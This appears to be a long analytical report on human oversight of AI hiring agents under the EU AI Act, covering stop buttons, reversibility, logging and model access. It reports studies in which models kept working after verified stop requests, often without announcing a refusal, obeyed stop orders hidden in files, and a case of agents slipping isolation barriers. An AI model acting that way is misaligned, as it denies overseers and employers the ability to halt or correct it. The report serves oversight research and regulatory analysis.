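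The last choice is whose instructions the model follows when they conflict, and whether it accepts an instruction to stop. This choice is difficult because, as *The Pushback Paradox* (2026) points out, a model should object to a harmful instruction, but a model that objects may also resist correction. The paper proposes a way to measure how far a single user instruction can move twelve current models from the action they would otherwise prefer.

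### Do models stop when told to?

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test so far. The researchers took 150 recordings of agents at work, 50 from each of two programming benchmarks and 50 from real sessions between developers and an agent. They cut each recording off at ten different points, inserted a request to stop and recorded what the model did next. With seven models and six wordings of the request, this made 63,000 tests. The model could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator. The researchers counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed stopping, refused to stop or kept working.

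With the signature check available, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on the first benchmark, 3.6% on the second and 1.4% on the real sessions. GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% on all three. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model with downloadable weights, failed in 0.9% of tests on the first benchmark and 11.7% on the second, so a low failure rate on one kind of task did not guarantee a low rate on another.

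In an earlier round, the researchers had sent the same requests as plain text, with no signature or other way to check them. They also hid requests to stop in files and query results that the agent read while working. The right response to these hidden requests was to carry on, because a stranger could have written them. The table shows the results on the second benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not stop, signature check available | Did not stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request, out of 32 |
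|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

Without a way to verify who was speaking, Qwen and Fable 5 were the best at ignoring hidden requests but also ignored many genuine ones, while Gemini obeyed nearly everything. This matters in recruitment because the agent reads text by 300 strangers, any of whom could include a sentence that looks like an order from the employer. Adding a signature that the model can check seems to reduce both problems considerably. However, the signature may not account for all of the improvement, because the two rounds also differed in other ways, such as the number of points at which the request arrived.

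The wording of the request also made a difference. In the round without a check, non-compliance was highest, at 31.1% on Terminal-Bench 2, when the agent was warned that it had nearly used up its budget and then ordered to stop. Some models treated this message as a reason to hurry. The non-compliance rate was 3.1% for an emergency halt in the name of a human overseer. In 77% of failures without a check, the model carried on without announcing a refusal, so an overseer who waited for a refusal would have missed them.

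In the real developer sessions, about 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had checked the signature and confirmed that the request was genuine. When models gave reasons, these were often that the task was unfinished or nearly finished. These may not be the real reasons, because a model's explanations can be only loosely related to its behaviour.

All the tasks involved programming, and the models only had to respond to a stop request. The tests would not detect a model that manipulated its operator into never sending one. Two other language models, used as judges, easily recognised that the benchmark tests were tests, and the models being tested may have done so too. If Gemini's 1.1% rate also applied in recruitment, an employer that told the agent to stop 100 times a year could expect it to continue about once.

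### Stopping is easier than correcting

Point (e) of Article 14(4) also covers intervening without ending the run, and agents seem fairly poor at taking corrections. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on simulated websites, with the user adding, revising or withdrawing an instruction during the task. Even capable agents often kept working from the old assumptions or gave an answer that did not match the new goal. Further messages from the user usually helped, but not reliably.

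In the recruitment run, the agent might acknowledge that the job is now part-time and still reject an applicant because he cannot work five days a week. It may have scored him under the old requirement and never recalculated the score. A safer design would have the program discard all saved scores and start scoring again when the recruiter changes a requirement.

Providers could also train models to accept being stopped or changed. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes altering an AI system's goal so that it has no reason to avoid an update or a shutdown. In a small simulated grid world, agents with the altered goal accepted shutdown at a high rate, while agents trained in the usual ways almost never did. In a second grid world, giving agents large rewards for accepting updates worked about as well as altering the goal. The paper also reports that the idea kept language models that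 wrote code from trying to avoid shutdown, but these models were told about the altered goal, not trained to have it. The results are promising, but the experiments are a long way from a commercial model.

### How people supervise agents in practice

Even if the agent always stops on request, someone has to make the request. In Claude Code, users approve each action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions in over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from about 5% to about 9%. Anthropic infers that as users gain experience, they shift from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

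That is plausible, but the figures could also mean that experienced users give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or supply missing technical context. Another 17% interrupted because it was slow or doing too much. In programming, a person can also run the code to see whether it works, whereas a recruiter has no comparable test for an applicant.

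Requiring a person to approve every action does not look much better. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may have been fine, so this does not prove carelessness, but people who click "yes" more than nine times in ten will be tempted to stop reading. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, for this reason welcomed Anthropic's automatic approval mode as safer than constant manual approval, but he noted that it would still have let the unwanted action through in 11% of cases.

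Anthropic advises lawmakers not to require human approval of every action, which it thinks would create friction without necessarily making anything safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it has an interest in the answer, but the recruitment agent shows that it is right about the general rule. For each of the 300 applicants, the agent opens the application, looks up a public profile, saves a score and sends a message. With ten calendar bookings, that comes to 1,210 actions. At 15 seconds each, the recruiter would spend five hours approving them, mostly for routine steps such as opening a file. Approving only the 300 messages would take an hour and a quarter and let her concentrate on the decisions that affect people.

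### What can a person undo?

In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, and 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls from limited information, and the company treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where developers can usually restore an earlier version.

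Anthropic's own example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and about a quarter of the recruitment agent's 1,210 actions are emails to applicants. Little can therefore be inferred about this agent from the overall 0.8% share of irreversible actions, and that average could include many agents like it.

The software company can make some of these actions reversible. If the program holds all rejections in an outbox for two days, the recruiter can read a sample, withdraw the doubtful ones and send the rest. The delay does the employer almost no harm. The company could also have the agent propose a time in each invitation without confirming it, so that the applicant loses less if the employer has to change the plan.

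For this agent, the software company could define a safe state as one in which no further message goes out, every interview in the calendar has a matching invitation, and a list shows what each applicant has been told. It can test this by running the agent on old applications with a dummy mail server, stopping it at 50 random moments and counting how often the calendar and the messages do not match. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility to include reversing an agent's actions as well as pausing and stopping it, and makes whoever controls the agent's working environment responsible for undoing the effects when necessary. Here, that would be the software company, the employer or both.

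Perez argues that the Act's "stop" button leaves open questions such as who may press it, when, and what counts as a safe state. He compares it with the red button on an escalator, where anyone can see the danger, anyone may press the button, and stopping is usually safe. Even so, in February 2026 a man was caught in an escalator at a station near Boston for more than 20 minutes, while riders passed him, before an employee stopped it. He later died. With an agent, the person watching may not see that anything is wrong.

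He also had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 that he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, cases of economic and informational harm mostly lacked someone with the legal authority to order it, while cases involving agents mostly lacked the technical means. The 80% is probably too high for AI use in general, because successful early stops are rarely reported. The finding on agents still suggests that system design deserves at least as much attention as the rules about who may stop the system.

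### Does Article 14 fit agents?

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary". Legal scholars have gone further but disagree on how much of Article 14 an agent can satisfy.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, are the most sceptical. They argue that Article 14(4) relies on a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents, since a person would have to be able to follow an agent's behaviour in real time, and halting or reversing its actions would have to be technically feasible. Someone has to anticipate the triggers for a kill switch, and a rollback needs a safe state to return to, which may not exist after an irreversible action.

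Gardhouse and colleagues are clearly right about speed, since no recruiter can follow an agent that sends several emails a second. Their point about triggers applies to automatic switches but much less to a person, who can press stop for a reason nobody foresaw. If an action is irreversible, that seems to be a reason to hold it back, not evidence that Article 14 cannot apply. The software company chooses which tools the agent gets, and it can leave to the recruiter any action it cannot make safe to stop. This makes the agent less useful, which Gardhouse and colleagues also raise as a problem, but Article 14 does not guarantee that every product will remain commercially viable.

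The complaint about the rules for model providers is harder to answer. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models lists the ability to evade human oversight as a source of risk, but contains little about emergency stops or other ways to control agents at the model level.

Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, think that agents can comply if the limits on them sit outside the model. A language model's training data includes many accounts of people and organisations evading oversight, and reinforcement learning may have rewarded the model for doing the same, so telling it not to evade oversight does not guarantee that it won't. For irreversible actions whose remaining risk would otherwise be unacceptable, they call for confirmation before important steps, an undo function where feasible, and limits on automation that the deployer can adjust. They also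 want the program to pause only the steps that depend on the disputed action, so the agent could go on booking the ten interviews while the recruiter thinks about one rejection.

The tests support the demand for external limits, since some models continued even after confirming that a stop request was genuine. Nannini and colleagues don't think the Act requires a person to approve everything beforehand. They read "appropriate and proportionate" to mean that the form of oversight should depend on the remaining risk, which seems the best reading of Article 14. For a rejection that could deprive someone of a job, it would be hard to argue that a review afterwards is enough.

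They also conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways its provider cannot trace may not lawfully go on the EU market. In April 2026 they presented this as current law, but the Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk requirements, to December 2027 for recruitment tools. Much also depends on what counts as untraceable. If the software company keeps the same model version and tools, and the agent has no memory between runs, its behaviour has little room to drift. An agent that remembers which applicants the recruiter liked last year, and gradually ranks similar people higher, fits their concern much better.

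*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes moving part of the oversight to before the agent acts. It argues that approving every step defeats the purpose of using an agent, while reviewing only overall patterns afterwards comes too late to prevent harm. The person overseeing the agent should therefore first write down the rules, values and limits it must work within, and when it must call her in. After each run, she reads what it did and revises the rules.

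For the planner job, the recruiter might write that a career break must not count against anyone, that the agent may invite at most ten people, and that it must ask her before rejecting anyone with more than five years of planning experience. The program can enforce the limit of ten with a few lines of code. It can enforce the rule on experience only if the model reads the CV correctly. Neither the program nor the recruiter can directly detect whether a career break lowered a score, so the recruiter would need the paired tests on old applications to check this.

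This approach fits paragraph 3 of Article 14, which ties oversight to a system's autonomy. It cannot replace the rest of the article, because paragraph 4(d) requires that the overseer can reject an output "in any particular situation", and a rule written in advance is not a decision about a particular applicant. Baum and colleagues accept this and present the advance rules as an addition to intervention during the run. The conditions for calling the recruiter are meant to bring her back into the process.

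They also take seriously the objection that such rules may create an illusion of control, with tidy documents that don't change what the agent does. They answer that their framework makes the illusion easier to spot, but this is true only if someone compares the rules with the agent's actions. They believe that current agents probably do not meet their conditions, and that companies should postpone high-risk uses if those conditions are necessary and cannot yet be met. That seems too strict for the recruitment agent, because their conditions concern whether an agent's behaviour follows a person's reasons in general, while Article 14 requires effective oversight of a particular system. A person may be able to oversee an agent with three tools and a two-day outbox even if its model reflects the recruiter's values imperfectly.

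### Can controls outside the model make up for its weaknesses?

The recruiter doesn't need the model's cooperation to stop it, which is the best reply to worries about the model. The Singapore Consensus advises developers to put shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's own reasoning, and *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) measured how much difference this makes. In the study, a server told agents to stop in the middle of a routine check. Two OpenAI models from 2024 never stopped in 40 attempts. When the stop notice appeared in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but carried on. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of attempts on the same task.

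Munirathinam then had the surrounding software end the run as soon as the notice appeared. This worked in all 120 attempts across six models, compared with 23% when the same task left the decision to the model. He acknowledges that this is unsurprising, because a program that stops calling the model does not depend on its answer. These are old models, and newer ones comply far more often, but a compliance rate of 99% is still less reliable than ending the run in software.

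Ordinary software can therefore largely make up for an unreliable model when the task is to enforce a stop, cap invitations or delay a letter. It helps much less with the quality of a decision. A polite rejection letter to the best applicant in the pool looks just like the other 289 and will pass every check on format, recipient and number. The recruiter can catch the mistake only if she has a reason to open that application.

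The controls also have to cover everything the agent can do. Some model providers run certain tools, such as web search, on their own servers, and the software company may see those actions only afterwards. If the agent has a general web browser with the recruiter's login, it can send a letter through the mail system without using the email tool, so the letter never passes through the outbox. The software company should therefore give the agent its own account, with access only to the functions it needs.

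A capable agent may also find unintended gaps in the barriers around it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They were being tested on hacking skills with reduced safeguards, so the incident is weak evidence of how a recruitment agent would behave, but the barriers they got past were outside the model. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion before it knew where the agents came from. Perez concludes that there should be a working stop at every point where someone could halt an agent, along with safeguards for when a stop fails. In the example, the software company's program could end the run, the employer's IT department could disable the agent's email account, and the model provider could cut off access to the model. The provider's stop would be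 the least precise, because it might also shut down the tool for every other employer that uses it.

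## What can a downstream provider build with the access it is given?

The software company can build its own stop button and outbox around any model, but it can show the recruiter only the signals that its program receives. Suppose an AI developer offers the same model over the internet and as weights that customers can download and run on their own computers. The model would judge the 300 applications for the planner job equally well either way. But customers who use it over the internet might receive only an answer and a short summary of the reasoning. Those who run the weights themselves could also store the full reasoning trace, read the probability of every token, examine the activity between the layers, and keep the same version for years.

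OpenAI makes some models that expose their raw reasoning trace and others that do not. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, firms that run gpt-oss, an open-weight model released in August 2025, should return the raw trace with each answer unless the customer declines it. OpenAI says its own hosted models will not offer this for now. gpt-oss is much weaker than those hosted models, so a company that chooses it for the trace will probably get more errors.

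### Hosted or downloaded

A software company that runs a downloaded model has access to the most signals, but it has to pay for hardware, keep the service secure and do without the model provider's monitoring. This access does not make the model behave better. In the shutdown tests by Biyani and colleagues, Qwen 3.8 27B, which anyone can download, ignored genuine stop requests on Terminal-Bench 2 more often than any other model tested.

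Some companies pay a hosting firm to run an open-weight model for them. The firm then decides which signals its customers receive, but a dissatisfied customer can take the same weights elsewhere. Closed models also reach customers through intermediaries, and the terms can differ. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud set their own retirement dates. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that the Act barely considers such platforms, although they could be pivotal for monitoring risks and sharing information. (Amazon and Microsoft, which both run such platforms, supported the project.)

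### What each feature allows

*Reasoning traces.* With the full trace, the software company can search for reasons that should play no part in hiring, though the trace may not faithfully reflect the model's reasoning, as described earlier. OpenAI hides the raw text and returns a summary on request, but the customer may first have to verify its organisation. OpenAI also reports how many reasoning tokens the model used, so the company can see when the model reasoned very little. Anthropic, too, returns only summaries, and on many models it omits even these by default. A developer's forum post, *Claude Code's "extended thinking" is a summary- not authentic thinking*, reports that customers need an enterprise agreement to get the full text, and warns against promising anyone an audit trail without it.

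A summary can still reveal a bad reason, but it can also omit one that the full trace mentions. Suppose traces mention a decisive line in the CV for 25 of 100 affected applicants, and the summaries keep four out of five of these mentions. The software company then sees the line for only 20 applicants. Summaries can also come back empty, as the developer JD42 reported for one type of OpenAI summary in *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*. A screen that displays summaries therefore needs to mark missing ones clearly, so that the recruiter doesn't mistake a blank for a case without problems.

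For a tool that asks a model yes/no questions about a CV, the token probability of "yes" is the most direct signal of the model's uncertainty. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists token probabilities as unsupported while a GPT-6 model is reasoning. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so a company that wants probabilities has to use GPT-6 Sol or the cheaper GPT-6 Luna with reasoning switched off.

Google has moved in the same direction. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced token probabilities for Gemini in July 2025 as a way to build more reliable applications. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the developer J_Kvt asked where they had gone. A reply, apparently from Google staff, said that Gemini 3 models no longer return them and that this was intended. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer whose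 program sorts text into categories described losing them from one day to the next. The affected models were previews, which customers should expect to change, but a recruitment tool that relied on token probabilities for its warnings would have lost those warnings overnight.

A newer Google product may fill the gap. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of Google's announcements, lists a Decisions API released on 11 November 2026. It answers yes/no, multiple-choice and rubric questions without generating text, and Google describes the answers as calibrated. The API would suit the tool's five questions per applicant, but another model would have to supply the quotations from the CV. The software company should still check the calibration on its own CVs.

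Customers used to be able to make a model's answers more repeatable, usually by setting its "temperature" to zero so that it always picked the most likely token. Anthropic removed this setting from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, OpenAI does not support it on GPT-6 models while they reason, and Google deprecated it in July. If an applicant disputes a result, the software company may therefore be unable to reproduce the model's answer, even with the same model.

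*Source citations.* Since May 2026, Google's file search has been able to return the page numbers where the model found its information. Page numbers help with long documents but are too coarse for a two-page CV. For the planner job, a quotation that ordinary code has checked against the application is more useful, and the software company can build this check with any model.

OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature restricts an answer to fields that the customer defines. The downstream provider could allow "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" for each requirement, plus one quotation, and leave no field for a persuasive paragraph. This guarantees the answer's format but not its accuracy. However, ordinary code can then calculate the score and check every quotation, which probably helps the recruiter more than a summary of the reasoning would.

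*Asking and correcting.* OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification. Customers can reduce how often it asks by using instructions that OpenAI suggests. Under one, the model prepares everything and asks for approval only when it has a concrete result, which would suit a recruiter who wants to see the rejection letters before they go out. Under another, it treats phrases such as "can you" as orders to act, so "Can you let the others know?" could lead it to send 290 letters. The recruiter can also correct GPT-6 models while they are working, without waiting for the current step to finish.

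*Fine-tuning.* The company can teach the model to answer "cannot tell" by training it further on the company's own examples, if the model's provider allows it. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new training from 6 January 2027. Google ended tuning in the Gemini API in May 2025. OpenAI retires a fine-tuned version along with its base model, so a company that has tuned GPT-4.1 will lose its version on 14 January 2027, when it can no longer train a replacement through the same service.

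*Internal activity.* Only a company that runs the weights itself can count on being able to use probes and similar tools.

The table sets out the main terms. OpenAI's retirement and reasoning terms are as of mid to late November 2026, and Anthropic's retirement terms are as of 3 December. Google's terms cover the period up to 3 December, except for its statement on notice, which comes from *Gemini deprecations* and dates from 1 June.

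| Feature | Hosted models | gpt-oss on the company's own computers |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning trace | OpenAI: summary on request. Anthropic: summary, left out by default on many models | Full trace |
| Token probabilities | OpenAI: only on GPT-6 models that can switch reasoning off. Google: none on Gemini 3 models | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI: existing customers only, until 6 January 2027. Google: none in the Gemini API | Yes |
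| Internal activity | No | Yes |
| Minimum notice before retirement | OpenAI: six months for most models. Anthropic: 60 days. Google: advance notice, no stated minimum | A downloaded copy does not expire |
| Calls to a retired model | OpenAI and Anthropic: fail. Google: a newer model often answers | Not applicable |

### Why model providers hold signals back

OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries of reasoning traces. When OpenAI first hid the traces in September 2024, it also cited competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train models on its reasoning. In this practice, known as distillation, a competitor collects thousands of traces and trains its own model to imitate them, which costs far less than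 developing the ability from scratch. Partly to prevent distillation, OpenAI now deletes stored reasoning from a conversation when a customer switches to another model family or another organisation.

The safety argument for hiding the raw trace has merit. If every customer can read the trace, the developer has a reason to train it to look good, and a model trained that way may learn to leave out what a monitor needs to see. Hiding the raw text lets the developer avoid this training and use the trace for its own monitoring. But this does not help the software company, which has to explain its product to recruiters and regulators.

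Privacy can also be a reason to hide the trace. On its newest models, OpenAI drops stored reasoning that would pass from one end user to another. Customers who do not let OpenAI store their data receive the reasoning in encrypted form, which they can send back but not read. For the recruitment tool, privacy is a weak reason to hide the trace, because the personal data in the trace came from CVs that the software company had sent.

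Willison objected that hiding how a model handled his instructions was a big step backwards for developers. For the recruiter, losing the raw trace probably matters less than losing the probabilities, since she has no time to read 300 traces but needs to know which of 1,500 judgments to check. Probabilities can also help someone copy a model, because they carry more information than the answer alone. That is a much weaker reason to withhold them for a choice between "yes" and "no", where a single number reveals very little about the model. Providers could safely offer that number, and Google's Decisions API suggests that at least one of them sees a market for it.

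### Records of every call

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that the records must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider once the system is on the market and by the deployer. The Act doesn't prescribe a format, but Articles 19 and 26 set a minimum retention period of six months.

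The software company can do most of this without the model provider's help, because every request passes through its own program. For each judgment, it can store the text it sent, the answer, the stated confidence, any tool the model used, what the recruiter did and when. The 1,500 entries for the planner job would take up about nine megabytes at 1,000 words each, so storage costs don't justify keeping less.

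The downstream provider's log will not contain the original text of anything the model provider withholds or rewrites. According to Amazon's guide to Bedrock, cited in the forum post *Fable 5 as an agent*, the server summarizes the text Claude Fable 5 writes between tool calls before returning it. If the recruitment agent wrote "I'll reject the remaining applicants now", the log might hold only a paraphrase. The log would still contain the full tool call, including the recipient and the letter, which is another reason to have the agent act through narrow, structured requests.

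The Help Net Security article also recommends signing each entry with a key that the agent cannot reach and linking it to the previous entry, so that nobody can alter the record unnoticed. Its author is building a product that does this, and Article 12 does not require it. Still, when an applicant complains, both the software company and the employer have an interest in what the log contains, so some protection against later edits seems sensible.

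A log can outlast the model that produced it. Suppose Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected an applicant on 29 September 2026. The next day Anthropic announced the model's retirement, and on 30 November it switched the model off. If the applicant complains in January, the software company can produce the record but can't rerun the application on the same model with the career break removed. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its old models and hopes to make them available again, but customers can't use them now. OpenAI may in some cases sell dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown date. If the software company had instead used a model whose weights it had downloaded, it could still run the test.

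### Safeguards that the model provider adds

Hosted models come with filters and monitors that the software company did not design. A filter might block the CV of an applicant who used to test companies' computer security, because the text resembles hacking instructions. If the program treats the missing judgment as "requirement not met", the applicant falls to the bottom of the list because of a safeguard unrelated to planning. The program should instead send the CV to the recruiter unscored.

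OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for signs that the model is acting against its instructions. According to OpenAI's developer guide, this monitoring runs alongside the model's work, so an action may be complete before the monitor flags a problem, and stopping the request does not undo the action. Customers can receive alerts in their own systems, but they have no general way to resume a conversation that the monitoring has stopped.

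This is a useful extra check on the recruitment agent, but OpenAI could stop a run after 140 of 290 rejection letters, and the agent could not carry on. The software company would need the two-day outbox and the list of what each applicant has been told so that the recruiter could finish by hand. It should also send the alert to someone at the employer who can read and act on it. A company that runs downloaded weights gets no such alerts unless it builds a monitor itself.

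### When the model changes under the tool

Google's changing plans for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and cheap model, show how hard it can be for a downstream provider to prepare for a model's replacement. On 1 June 2026, Google's table listed 16 October as the earliest shutdown date and recommended Gemini 3.5 Flash as the replacement. On 18 September, Google wrote that its 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. On 2 November, it announced that from 1 December it would automatically redirect calls from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A software company that had tested the recommended replacement in the summer then had 29 days to test a different model.

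Other models were replaced faster. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August and by 8 October, eight weeks later, was redirecting calls for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini 4 Argon came out on 13 October, and on 1 December customers learned that a different model would take over its calls in two weeks. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, though it gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

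Google's method keeps customers' products running, which is what most of them want. For a high-risk system, a failed call is often safer, because the software company notices at once that it needs a new model. If another model answers under the old name, the recruiter keeps getting scores from a model that nobody has tested for this job. The change may come in the middle of a recruitment round, so that one model scores 150 applicants and another scores the remaining 150 in the same ranking. The log should therefore record both the version the program requested and, if the interface reports it, the version that answered.

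Suppose the recruitment tool ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and used its token probabilities to find doubtful judgments. If the forum reply about Gemini 3 models also holds for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the tool lost those probabilities on 1 December, along with all the warnings based on them.

Suppose the company had instead asked the model to state its confidence and sent every judgment below 90% to the recruiter. With the old model, 300 of the 1,500 judgments fell below the cut-off and 90 of those were wrong, as were 36 of the other 1,200. The new model makes fewer errors in total, 90 instead of 126, but it is also more confident. Only 100 of its judgments fall below 90%, and 30 of those are wrong. The other 1,400 contain 60 errors, so the number of errors that are not sent to the recruiter rises from 36 to 60.

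So the number of errors without a warning has risen from 36 to 60. If the recruiter corrects 80% of the errors she is warned about and wrongly changes 5% of the correct judgments that carry a warning, about 65 wrong judgments remained with the old model and about 70 remain with the new one. The more accurate model has made the result slightly worse, and her screen, which now shows fewer warnings, gives her no reason to suspect it.

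The company can find this out, but only with a large test. In a sample of 400 judgments with known answers, the old model would make about 10 errors above the cut-off and the new one about 16, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To be reasonably sure, the company would need around 4,000 judgments, which would take about 67 hours to label at a minute each. The correct answers stay the same when the model changes, so the company only has to label them once, provided it does so before the retirement notice arrives. The drop from 300 warnings to 100 is visible immediately and requires no labels, so a simple alarm for sudden changes in the number of warnings would catch many silent updates.

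Once it has the results, the company can raise the cut-off until the share of errors without a warning returns to its old level. It should also repeat the paired tests for career breaks and for the recruiter's opinion, since the new model may treat them differently. If the screen has changed too, for example because the quotations are longer, it should repeat the trial with planted errors. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests on both models before they switch, but it has scheduled its own testing service to shut down on 30 November 2026, so customers who used it also have to move their tests elsewhere.

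Published measurements show that the changes can be large. GPT-6 Astra has far more control over its reasoning trace than GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-4 was much more accurate than GPT-3.5 at the same confidence. A routine update will probably change less than these differences between generations, but Google also moved customers across a generation when it sent them from Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

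### Is a new model a substantial modification?

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change to a system already on the market is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the provider assessed it. Article 43(4) then requires a new conformity assessment. Providers of recruitment tools carry out this assessment themselves, without an outside body, so most of the work is testing and paperwork.

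The switch in the example would very likely qualify as a substantial modification if the company had not planned for it. The tool's purpose is the same, but more errors now reach the recruiter without a warning, which affects both the tool's accuracy and the oversight that Article 14 requires. The definition covers changes to the system regardless of who causes them, so an automatic replacement by the model provider counts just as much as one the software company chose.

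If the retest shows that the new model performs at least as well on every measure, the case for treating the replacement as a substantial modification is much weaker, because compliance is unaffected. Without the retest, the company cannot show whether it needs a new assessment.

The company can also plan for the change, since providers eventually retire their hosted models. Its original assessment could specify the labelled applications to test with, the highest acceptable share of errors without a warning and the largest acceptable effect of a career break, and require the ranking to be switched off if a new model fails. A replacement that passes would then be a planned change. Reserving the right to switch models at any time would probably not be enough, because the company would not have assessed anything by doing so. The company must also be able to test before the switch, and 60 days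 would be enough time if the labelled applications were ready. If the model is replaced automatically at two weeks' notice, it may be safest to turn the ranking off and have the recruiter read the applications herself until the tests are finished.

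## Who answers for oversight when the model came from another company?

The Act holds the provider of a high-risk system responsible for the whole system, including parts from other companies, and mostly leaves that provider to obtain what it needs from its suppliers. Suppose the model provider replaces the model inside the recruitment tool and the tool stops showing warnings to the recruiter. The software company has to repair the tool or stop selling it, even though it had no say in the change.

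### The software company, the employer and the AI developer

Under Article 16, the software company, as the system's provider, must make sure that the tool meets all the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. It must also run a quality management system, keep technical documentation, carry out the conformity assessment, register the tool in an EU database and correct it if it does not comply. The article does not reduce these duties when the fault lies in the model. If the model presents every guess as certain, the software company has to find another way to show the recruiter which judgments to doubt, or use a different model.

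Under Article 26, the employer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough support and authority. A recruiter probably has too little authority if she needs her manager's signature to interview a candidate the tool ranked low but can reject that candidate without it.

The employer must also monitor the tool using its instructions. If these state that the tool normally marks about 300 of 1,500 judgments as doubtful, a recruiter who sees only 100 marked has a reason to call the software company. If the employer has reason to think the tool endangers people's fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, the employer must stop using the tool and inform the software company and the authorities. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help decide about them.

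Once these rules apply to recruitment tools in December 2027, authorities can fine a company that breaks Article 16 or 26 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts.

The AI developer has duties for its model under Chapter V of the Act. The Act also covers companies outside the EU that place models on the EU market, as shown in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law. The developer must document the model for the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning risks on a very large scale, and report serious incidents. None of these duties requires the developer to check whether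 a recruiter can oversee a particular tool.

In *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, the lawyer Fabian Teichmann (2026) explains this division mainly by control. He argues that whoever controls the design should answer for it, and whoever controls the setting should answer for the use. He concludes that the actor who can intervene in real time, typically the deployer, must make sure that human oversight works, and cites Article 14 for this. That reading of Article 14 is too loose, since the article puts its duty on the system's provider.

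### When a buyer becomes the provider

Under Article 25(1), a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system that someone else built if it puts its own name on the system or makes a substantial modification that leaves it high-risk. A company also becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

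The last case could surprise an employer. Suppose its personnel manager pastes 300 CVs into an ordinary chat assistant and asks for a ranking. If the maker never intended the assistant for recruitment, the employer has very likely changed its purpose and taken on all the duties in Article 16, including the conformity assessment. Few employers could carry out that assessment without knowing how the product works.

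The original maker must then cooperate closely with the new provider and supply the necessary information, technical access and other assistance, according to the current text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* page. Since July 2026, the article has specified that this includes, where relevant, providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing and validation.

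The maker has no duty to help if it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The employer that ranks applicants with the assistant anyway would be the provider of a high-risk system and would have no right to the maker's help.

Under the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, consistently excluding high-risk uses would also keep them out of the assistant's intended purpose, so its maker has a second reason to exclude them. That is reasonable if employers then buy a tool made for recruitment, but it works badly if their staff keep pasting CVs into the assistant. The assistant's maker may be the only company able to notice that they are doing so.

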